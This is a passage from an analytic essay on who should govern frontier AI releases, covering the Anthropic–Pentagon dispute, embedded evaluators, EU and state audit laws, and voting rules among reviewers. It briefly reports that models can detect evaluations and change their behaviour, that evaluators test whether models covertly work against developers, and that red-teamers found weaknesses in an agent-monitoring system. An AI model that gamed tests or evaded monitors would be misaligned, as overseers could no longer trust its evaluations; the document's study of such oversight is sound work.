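It is harder to hold a president responsible for punishing a company than for openly ordering it to remove a safeguard. A president who gives such an order has to cite a law, and a court can check whether the law permits it. Threatening to ruin the company can get the same result without an order. Punishing one company also affects others. Technology trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of leading AI companies warned that the measures would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers.

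The government would have overridden Anthropic's safeguards only if it had forced the company to provide Claude for uses that Anthropic's policy prohibited. Hegseth threatened this on February 24 when he raised the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and put them ahead of other customers'. He designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, and Lin reports no order under the act. She noted that the two threats contradicted each other, since invoking the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger. The government also kept exploring uses for the company's Mythos model after the designation.

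It is uncertain whether the government could have used the act to remove the restrictions. The act's regulations let a supplier reject an order if the customer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that a term forbidding the military's intended use defeats the purpose of the law. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would have been harder to justify than forcing it to sell the existing model, because the act's power to prioritize orders mainly concerns who gets a product first.

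On February 27, Hegseth declared that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. But the Pentagon's existing terms already prohibited the two disputed uses, so continued service did not require Anthropic to break its commitment. Amodei had already offered to help with the transition.

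### Who should decide on military use

The case for the government is strongest when lives depend on a supplier's decision. In 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to use it in an attack on the Russian fleet. Whether or not he was right, a businessman whom Ukraine's voters could not remove had decided what their country could attempt in a war. A company that can forbid the use of its product for surveillance could also forbid its use in defending an ally. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as worrying that AI models with too many constraints might shut down without warning and make important operations fail.

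In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses. This position is more careful than Hegseth's, because it lets Anthropic leave. It also gives the military a good reason to insist on clear terms before it depends on a model. But it doesn't justify a boycott, since Anthropic had offered to leave.

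The case for the company rests partly on its knowledge of how its model fails. Nobody would expect an engine maker to certify an engine for speeds at which it might explode. If Anthropic finds in testing that Claude can't reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, the fact that the government was elected does not make Claude more accurate. Nor could American voters' approval fully answer the objection, because the civilians at risk would often be foreigners with no vote in the United States. However, the Pentagon can test Claude too, and it knows far more about combat. If it found that Claude made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, Anthropic's reliability objection would lose most of its force.

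On surveillance, Anthropic has less expertise but a better reply to the argument that elected governments should decide. Officials have the right to decide because voters can find out what they do, organise against them and replace them. Mass surveillance makes it more dangerous for opponents of the government to do these things. An official who demands it is asking for power over the people whose control of him justifies his authority. A court might accept such a programme if Congress had debated it, limited it and provided for outside oversight, but a defence secretary's assurance that the use is lawful is a much weaker safeguard.

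Anthropic's refusal left the government with more options than a forced sale would have left Anthropic. The Pentagon could buy another model, build its own, or ask Congress for a law. If Anthropic had been forced to sell, it would have had no way to learn whether the military was using Claude to monitor Americans, and the public might have learned only from another leak. As long as no statute covers these uses, the better rule is that the military decides what to do with the tools it can buy, and the developer decides what it will sell. Congress could change that by requiring developers to supply models for specified uses, which would require its members to vote openly for the surveillance or weapons they wanted companies to support.

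## Outside expert panels and auditors

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether Claude was reliable enough to control weapons. Outside experts could have tested that without having a model to sell or a war to fight, but their answer might not have changed anything. Outside bodies differ in what happens after they report a problem:

- A body that informs tells the company or the public what it found, and the company decides what to do.
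- A body that triggers can start another body's procedure, such as a regulator's investigation.
- A body that certifies gives or refuses a certificate that is worth something to the developer, such as a better defence in court.
- A body that binds makes a decision the developer has to follow.

Suppose an outside panel in the release case agrees with the safety team that the evidence for the safeguards is insufficient. The panel can stop the sale only if its decision is binding. If its role is only to inform the company, the chief executive can still sell the model. If its findings can trigger a regulatory review, the regulator, which has so far been silent, may have to start one. If the panel certifies models, the company can sell this one without a certificate but may find it harder to defend itself in court.

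### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer and report what they find. On October 15, Anthropic gave six METR researchers computers, office space and the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

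Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in a few predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have weaker terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

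Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair about access, but METR lacks an examiner's power. A bank examiner reports to an agency that can restrict the bank's business, whereas METR is a nonprofit that Anthropic invited in.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluations, while nonprofits in pilot projects would use their own funds. Accenture has also run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer while doing other significant business with it. Their worry is reasonable because a consultancy could lose much more from a damaged partnership than it earns from the evaluation.

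OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four assessors. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this, and METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro.

Altman had promised "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This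 could deter the employees with the most serious concerns. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

None of these evaluators can stop a release, but their findings can lead a company to make changes. After reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said it expected the company to revise the public version. METR (2026) reports that, in another project, one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A developer has its own reasons to repair a monitoring system, since the next runaway agent might damage it, but it has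 much less reason to act on a finding that would require it to give up a profitable release.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Commission selects the members of the EU's scientific panel, which can have up to 60, and funds its work. The members must be experts in AI and independent of the companies that provide it. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, they can send the Commission's AI Office a qualified alert if they have reason to suspect either of two things:

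- a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level;
- a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class.

The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The Commission may then evaluate the model or do nothing. The panel can't order a model off the market or force the Commission to do so. But officials who ignored a reasoned alert would have trouble justifying their decision if the danger turned out to be real.

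The panel's weak point is that it has no right to enter a developer's offices or test an unreleased model. It can ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its work, but the Commission decides whether to do so. Evaluators hired by developers face similar problems. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that these evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, and that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

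The panel has a better mandate than METR because a public institution chose its members under a law that elected representatives passed. Amodei's June proposal would divide the work similarly in the United States. Qualified third parties would test models, and the government would then decide whether to block them, according to The Decoder.

### Audits in California, Illinois and the White House accord

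California's governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations, auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. Those that do may pay market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm the model caused, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

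*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls this a first-in-the-nation framework, although Connecticut had enacted a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations that spring.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces earlier drafts that would have made a certificate more valuable to developers. Private bodies designated by the attorney general could have certified a model and later withdrawn the certificate. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Withdrawal would therefore have deprived the developer of a strong defence. The final law protects victims from lax certification but gives developers much less reason to seek a strict certificate.

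A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may check whether a company's controls comply with state AI law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they may not audit systems they helped to build, or assign anyone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. One draft also banned auditors from accepting a job there for a year afterwards, but legislators removed the ban, so an auditor can still hope to be hired once the audit ends.

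The auditor's report goes to the company and must list any gaps in the evidence or access. Neither California law entitles auditors to see material a developer wants to withhold, or requires a developer to delay a release because of an unfavorable report.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an audit every year starting in 2028, so they cannot avoid scrutiny by never hiring an auditor. But because leading developers release several models a year, an annual audit may cover a model only after customers have used it for months.

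The voluntary White House accord of September 29 applies to six companies: Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, whose reports go to an independent committee of the company's board. The committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a single testing method or a government-appointed auditor.

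Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). This makes the company's own intentions the standard. If a developer built a filter to stop 90% of dangerous requests and it stops 90%, the auditor can report that it works as intended, even if the other 10% would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

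| Outside body | Who appoints it | Who pays | Effect of a negative finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | At Anthropic, the company pays Accenture, and nonprofits use their own funds | Informs the company and often the public |
| EU scientific panel | The Commission | The Commission | Lets the Commission start an evaluation |
| Californian verification organisations | The developer, from those the state has designated | The developer | May count against the developer in court |
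| Illinois auditors | Apparently the developer | Apparently the developer | Shows a failing, but releases don't wait for the annual audit |
| Auditors under the accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | Goes to the board committee |

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, would give outside bodies much more power. She and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). It works as follows:

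1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve those outcomes.
3. Each developer must buy regulation from one of them and follow its rules.
4. The private regulators compete, which gives them a reason to find cheaper and better methods.
5. The government checks the outcomes and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

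In the release case, the private regulator could forbid the sale, and the developer would have to comply or lose its right to operate. Supporters argue that a private regulator would understand the technology better than legislators do and could revise its rules faster.

The fifth step is the hardest to apply to catastrophes. The government could compare two regulators of self-driving cars by counting crashes. But suppose one AI regulator allows a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe among its clients and another allows 1%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 99.5% under the first and 95% under the second. Neither would probably have a catastrophe on its record, so the government couldn't tell from their records that the second had allowed ten times the risk.

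LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under the leading proposals, developers would normally choose and pay the organisations that certify them. The objection applies to the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. If a strict verifier delays releases and a lenient one doesn't, competing developers may choose the lenient one.

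An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this objection. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factories. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than audits of a language model. Even so, a state could assign AI auditors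 at random and pay them from a common fund.

LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer has to pay when a model it covers causes harm, so it has its own reason to examine the safeguards. If the law forbade releases without insurance, and every insurer refused to cover the model in the release case, the chief executive couldn't sell it.

Insurers care about the damages they might have to pay, which may be much less than the harm. Suppose a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $10 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $100 million. The insurer would charge for only a fiftieth of the expected harm, and a profitable developer would hardly notice the premium. Insurers may also refuse cover. Shana Mansbach of Fathom, a think tank that supports independent verification, said in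 February 2026 that insurers were declining to cover products that use AI, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). Compulsory insurance could therefore block safe models as well as dangerous ones until a market developed. It seems better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to an engineered epidemic.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta must follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board also makes recommendations on general policy, which Meta must respond to but need not adopt.

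*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. This figure probably overstates Meta's compliance, because both writers are members of the board and "in part" could cover a very small change.

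A 2023 case shows the difference between the board's power to give orders and its power to make recommendations. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, had threatened his opponents with violence in a Facebook video. Meta followed the board's order to remove the video but refused its recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months. In January 2025, Meta relaxed its hate speech rules and ended its American fact-checking programme, changes that affected far more posts than the board could review.

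The board's money comes from a trust, which makes it harder for Meta to punish an unwelcome ruling. Meta committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. But Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, by one of the board's founding members, acknowledges that Meta is still the only contributor. Meta also chose many of the first members, although the board now recruits its own. Meta may be unable to take back what it has already given, but the board's members know that Meta will decide whether to give more.

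For a developer, a single release decision would correspond to a single post, and the safety framework to Meta's general rules. The panel would have to apply the framework as it stood when the developer began testing the model, so that the developer couldn't escape a ruling by amending the framework first.

### Drug advisory committees

The FDA often asks a committee of outside experts whether it should approve a drug. The agency appoints the members, pays them and checks them for conflicts of interest. They read the company's data and the agency's own analysis, usually question both sides at a public meeting, and then take a vote that the FDA doesn't have to follow.

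The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' recommendations. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Audrey Zhang and colleagues, 2019) examined votes on drugs, medical devices and other products from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from 22% of the recommendations. It was stricter than the committee in about three-quarters of those cases and more lenient in the rest.

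Joseph Daval and colleagues (2023) found the opposite tendency in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, which covers 2010 to 2021. The FDA approved 97% of the drugs that committees supported but turned down only 67% of those they opposed, so it was about ten times as likely to go against a negative vote as a positive one.

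Zhang's team included devices and a wider range of decisions, which may explain some of the conflict between the two studies. Timing may also matter, since the FDA sometimes turns down a drug after a favourable vote and approves it once the company has supplied more data. Both studies suggest that an agency will usually follow published expert advice without being forced to, but Daval's results are a reason not to expect a negative vote to work like a veto.

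In November 2020, an FDA advisory committee considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Ten members voted no on whether the main favourable trial was good evidence that the drug worked, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three members resigned in protest. As in the Plan B dispute, the experts' advice was on record, so outsiders could see that officials had departed from it.

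### Would the same methods work for AI?

A drug committee advises an agency that can keep the product off the market and earns nothing from selling it. An outside panel that advised the chief executive in the release case would be advising someone who wants to sell. The FDA's record of following advice is therefore better evidence about a panel that reports to a regulator than about METR's position inside Anthropic. Meta's record with its Oversight Board is a closer comparison, but obeying the board on one post costs Meta almost nothing. Obeying a panel on one model could cost a developer billions of dollars, so a developer that had followed 200 inexpensive rulings might still fight the first expensive one.

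The Oversight Board also normally deals with posts that are already online, and Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed. A panel on AI releases would have to rule before the sale, so it would need access during development and would have to work quickly. The Oversight Board can decide urgent cases in as little as two days, but its members only have to understand a post and its context. A panel would need months of familiarity with a model to judge its safeguards that fast, and evaluators already inside the company can have that familiarity.

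An AI panel would also find it harder to work in public than a drug committee does, because the details of a jailbreak would help attackers, while knowing about a side effect doesn't help anyone cause it. The panel could publish its vote, its reasons in general terms and the number of successful attacks, and keep the methods secret. Outsiders would then have less to check than they have with drugs, so they would depend more on the panel's independence.

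These differences are a reason to give a binding panel a narrow question, such as whether the developer has kept its promise. Experts can answer that from the evidence, and a developer can agree in advance to accept their answer. Like a safety team or trustees, the panel could stop a release but couldn't authorise a danger that the promise ruled out.

A panel also needs the power to open a case itself. The FDA decides when to consult its drug committees, and Daval's team found that the number of committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. The committees can't restrain the agency through their votes in cases they never see. If the panel in the release case could only answer questions from the chief executive, she could avoid a negative finding by not consulting it.

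## How several bodies can share the decision

A safety team, an outside panel and a regulator could all review the same model before its release. If all three have to approve, the third reviewer can make the public safer by catching a danger the others missed. If one approval is enough, adding a third reviewer increases the risk, because it may approve a dangerous model that the other two rejected.

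### All three, two of three, or any one

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of arranging fallible decision-makers. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, each decision-maker can go ahead alone, so one can approve a project that another has rejected. In an earlier version of the article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) proved that if the reviewers are equally able, a polyarchy accepts more of the good projects and more of the bad ones than a hierarchy does.

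Suppose three reviewers judge 1,000 AI models, of which 100 are unsafe. Each reviewer approves 20% of the unsafe models and rejects 20% of the safe ones, and their errors are independent.

- If all three must approve, an unsafe model gets through only when all three err, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. A safe model gets through only when all three are right, which happens 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, so the reviewers block the other 48.8%.
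- If one approval is enough, the figures reverse. The reviewers let through 48.8% of unsafe models and block 0.8% of safe ones.
- Under majority rule, a wrong decision requires two or three errors. The chance of that is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%, for safe and unsafe models alike.

| Rule | Unsafe models released, out of 100 | Safe models held back, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0.8 | 439.2 |
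| Two of three must approve | 10.4 | 93.6 |
| One approval is enough | 48.8 | 7.2 |

Majority rule and the rule of three approvals give different results only for models that get exactly two approvals. That group contains 9.6 unsafe models and 345.6 safe ones, so requiring a third approval prevents 9.6 wrong releases and causes 345.6 wrong delays. Since 345.6 ÷ 9.6 = 36, requiring it reduces expected harm only if a wrong release is more than 36 times as harmful as a wrong delay.

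The same comparison for models with exactly one approval gives a ratio of 2.25. If a wrong release is less than 2.25 times as bad as a wrong delay, one approval should be enough, and between 2.25 and 36 majority rule is best. Above 576, even three approvals are too few, and it would be better to wait for more reviews before releasing anything.

These figures depend on how common unsafe models are. If half the models were unsafe, requiring all three approvals would be worthwhile at any ratio above 4. More generally, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) showed in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that the worse the projects are, the more approvals a committee should require.

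### Someone has to set the ratio

In the earlier example about how much evidence is enough, the chief executive thought a wrongful release was 9 times as bad as a wrongful delay, and the safety team thought it was 99 times as bad. With the three reviewers described above, the chief executive should want majority rule and the safety team should want to require all three approvals, even if the two agree on every fact about the model.

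Choosing between a ratio of 9 and a ratio of 99 is a value judgement, so reviewers who choose their own voting rule also decide how much danger the public should bear. A legislature could set the ratio, or at least the voting rule that follows from it, before anyone knows which model is under review. It would probably need more than one ratio, because wrongly releasing a model that helps people make pathogens is much worse than wrongly releasing one that helps them write spam.

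Some people will reject any ratio. If the head of the safety team believes that a company should never expose strangers to a catastrophe, no voting rule will satisfy her, because even requiring three approvals lets through 0.8% of unsafe models. Her position is coherent, but it means opposing every release above the threshold. A legislature should debate it openly instead of leaving it to a reviewer's vote.

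### When reviewers make the same mistake

More reviewers can reduce both kinds of error at once. If four of five independent reviewers of the same quality must approve, they let through 0.7% of unsafe models and block 26.3% of safe ones. Both figures are lower than when three reviewers must all approve. A lone dissenter among the five is often wrong, and the rule lets the other four proceed.

The improvement depends on independence. Suppose that in one case out of ten, all three original reviewers rely on the same misleading test and get the model wrong. In the other nine, each errs independently 11.1% of the time, so each is still wrong 20% of the time overall (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2). An unsafe model now gets all three approvals with a probability of

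0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ = 10.1%,

which is more than twelve times the earlier 0.8%. Under majority rule, the figure rises from 10.4% to 13.1%. Requiring the third approval now prevents only about 3 wrong releases per 1,000 models and causes 213 wrong delays, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong release costs more than 72 times as much as a wrong delay. Two extra reviewers who trusted the same test would hardly help, because 10.1% of unsafe models would still get through under the four-of-five rule.

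An AI model can lead several reviewers to make the same mistake. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Such a model could mislead every reviewer who relied on staged tests, even if they were all honest and independent of the developer. A panel would do better if its members used different methods. One could attack the safeguards, another could examine the model's internal workings, and a third could study how a small group of customers uses it.

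Reviewers may also become less careful when they know that others will check their work. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, reviewers in a hierarchy set a lower bar than firms in a polyarchy. The hierarchy chooses the bar that gives the best overall result, which can be lower because two reviewers check every project it accepts. Each firm in a polyarchy pursues only its own profit and knows that nobody will recheck what it accepts. A lower bar is sensible if reviewers know how strict the others are, but the protection shrinks quickly if they misjudge this. If each of the three reviewers approved 30% of unsafe models instead of 20%, the share approved by all three would rise from 0.8% to 2.7%.

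### The unilateralist's curse

A developer may require five internal approvals, but if four rivals can build a similar model, the industry as a whole is a polyarchy, meaning that any one of the five companies can release the model to the public. If the model is unsafe and each company independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

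When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that member is usually too optimistic. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. For example, many Australian landowners could have introduced wild rabbits in 1859, but it took only one. Thomas Austin released some because he thought a few could do little harm, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

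In the mathematical version, each agent's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and the agent acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is below zero by one standard deviation, the typical size of an error. A single agent then acts wrongly 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The problem arises even though every agent in the model is well-intentioned and careful, and commercial competition would make it worse.

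Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The agents could share their evidence, or each could demand a wider margin of safety, as sensible bidders at an auction offer less than they think an item is worth because the winner has usually overestimated it. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, each of four agents should act only when its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. The agents could also accept a group decision even when they disagree with it, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended experiments with recombinant DNA until a conference the following year agreed on safety guidelines.

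All these remedies require nearly everyone to take part. One cautious AI developer can't prevent the release if a rival goes ahead, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge to pause. A vote among developers would help, but Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote limited to those able to act can skew the result. People who thought such models too dangerous to build never founded a company to build them, so they would have no vote, and neither would most of the people at risk.

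The unilateralist's curse matters less where later checks exist. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite possible side effects, because many later stages of testing are there to catch them. Similarly, one body's approval could be enough to give a new AI model to fifty outside testers under supervision, but not to sell it to everyone. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three categories.

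Acting alone has also done much good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if people had always followed their principle, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that concession to argue for unilateral action. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. Successful rebels may, however, be more memorable than harmful ones. Leaking evidence also differs from releasing a model, because an employee who tells a regulator about hidden test results acts alone but leaves the decision about the model to others, while a chief executive who releases it decides for everyone. The curse is therefore a strong reason not to let any single body relax a safety commitment, but only a weak reason to oppose whistleblowers.

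### A public limit that experts apply

A legislature can decide how much risk is acceptable, and experts can judge whether a particular model is within that limit. British nuclear regulation works roughly like this. Under the limits cited in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

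AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which they choose themselves and which don't measure how likely a model is to kill anyone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk because it found no evidence that the developer had consulted either.

The best objection to a public limit on AI risk is that nobody can measure whether a model is within it. Engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, but experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by a factor of ten or more. If the law allowed a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the experts who had to guess whether a model met that limit would in effect be deciding how much danger the public should bear. The legislature could reduce their discretion by setting limits on things that testers can count, such as requiring that attackers with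 a month and a stated budget succeed no more than twice in 200 attempts. Such a limit is only loosely related to the number of deaths it would prevent, but legislators would understand what they were requiring.

### Tightening alone, relaxing together

Another arrangement lets any one of several bodies tighten a commitment but requires all of them to agree to relax one. For example, the safety team, the board, an outside panel and the regulator could each withhold a model alone, but all four would have to agree to release one that the developer had promised to withhold. The arrangement is stricter about releases because they are harder to reverse than decisions to withhold, and it prevents the most optimistic body from deciding for everyone.

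The worst weakness of giving each body a veto is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues show that when any member of a group can block a project, the most pessimistic member decides, and too few projects go ahead. If each of the four bodies wrongly objects to 20% of safe models, and their errors are independent, 59% of safe models will be blocked. The bodies may also object for bad reasons. In the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, the Soviet Union repeatedly blocked new countries from joining the UN in its early years. A minister who controlled the AI regulator could similarly block a model to force an unrelated concession from its developer.

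Requiring a majority instead of unanimous consent would prevent many of these mistakes but would also let through more unsafe models. It may be better to let a single body block a release briefly and require others to agree before the block continues. A body that spots a danger could then act quickly, without having to persuade three others while the model is already on sale.

### Providers control release, deployers control use

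In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) divides authority by type of decision. Providers, the companies that develop models, would decide whether to release a dangerous capability, because they see the evidence about it first. Deployers, the organisations that use a model in their work, would decide whether the model may take a particular action. When the capability and the action both carry serious risks, the provider and the deployer would have to agree.

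The argument for giving deployers a say is that they know things the developer doesn't and face the consequences of mistakes. Suppose a bank's AI agent is about to send a customer's file to an outside law firm. The model's developer can't know whether the bank has approved that firm or whether the account belongs to the right person, and the bank will have to explain any mistake to its customer and its regulator.

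Wang has an interest in this conclusion. Wang works for Ond Holdings and earlier wrote *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026), which describes OSuite, a system that records and controls such approvals. Wang acknowledges that being close to this work may bias the comparison. The argument about the bank is still convincing, because it doesn't depend on which software keeps the records.

The argument for letting the deployer decide is much less convincing when someone else would suffer the harm. A bank bears many of the consequences of its own mistakes, but a customer who uses a model to make a pathogen imposes them on strangers. If the Pentagon used a model to monitor Americans, the Pentagon would be the deployer, but the people it monitored would bear the consequences. Wang accepts that providers may need an emergency veto over catastrophic uses, which helps in the pathogen case. But a provider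 that profits from releasing a model is poorly suited to be the only safeguard against such uses, so this division of authority still needs another body to oversee the provider.

A legislature or regulator could also decide who may become a deployer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that company frameworks and compute thresholds set developers' obligations as models become more capable, but do little to determine who may then get access to those capabilities. It proposes tiers of access based on the same thresholds. For example, a hospital's security staff might get a model that can repair software flaws, while the general public gets a version that can't.

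### The release case under each arrangement

In the release case, the safety team and the chief executive disagree about the safeguards, a poll favours the release, and the regulator has not ruled. The table shows what would happen under each arrangement, first with these facts and then with two changes to them.

| Arrangement | Original dispute | Experts split evenly | Delay is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
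| Legislature sets the limit, experts apply it | No release if the law makes the developer prove safety | No release, for the same reason | No release unless the law has an emergency exception |
| Any body may tighten, all must agree to relax | No release, because the safety team objects | No release, because some experts object | No release until the slowest body agrees |
| Provider controls release, deployers control use | The company decides, so the chief executive can probably sell | The chief executive can probably sell | The company can supply hospitals the same day |

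A public limit would settle the original dispute well if the legislature had already set one. The agency would find that the developer had not met the standard, because nobody can tell whether the safeguards fail. It would disregard the poll, although respondents could ask their representatives to change the standard. Without such a law, the arrangement wouldn't settle the dispute, and the parties would have only the company's promise.

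Requiring joint consent to relax a safety commitment protects the commitment even if the legislature has done nothing. The chief executive would need the agreement of the safety team, the board, the panel and the regulator. But the regulator could then keep a safe model off the market forever by not responding, so the rule is unfair to the developer unless the regulator faces a deadline.

Wang's division does little to settle the original dispute. It gives the decision to the provider but doesn't specify whether the safety team or the chief executive acts for the provider. A hospital could refuse to use the model, but that wouldn't protect its patients from someone else's use of it.

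Suppose an outside panel of four splits two against two. If the members err 20% of the time in either direction, a tie is equally likely for a safe model and an unsafe one, so it provides no evidence. With one model in ten unsafe, this one still has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Releasing it has the lower expected harm only if a wrong release is less than 9 times as bad as a wrong delay. The chief executive, who put that ratio at exactly 9, would be indifferent, and the safety team would want to wait.

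A tie can be informative if the panel has a known leaning. Suppose each member is very cautious, approving only 5% of unsafe models and 60% of safe ones. A 2–2 tie would then lower the chance that the model is unsafe from 10% to less than 0.5%. Few AI panels have a long enough record for this calculation, so a legislature should decide in advance what a tie means. In the release case, the developer promised to show that the safeguards work. It hasn't done so if half the experts remain unconvinced, so the model should stay off sale.

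Before accepting a tie, the panel's chair should find out what the members disagree about. If two think the risk is 1% and two think it is 20%, another month of tests might bring their estimates closer. If all four think it is 5% but disagree about whether that is acceptable, more tests are unlikely to help, and whoever sets the limit on acceptable risk should decide.

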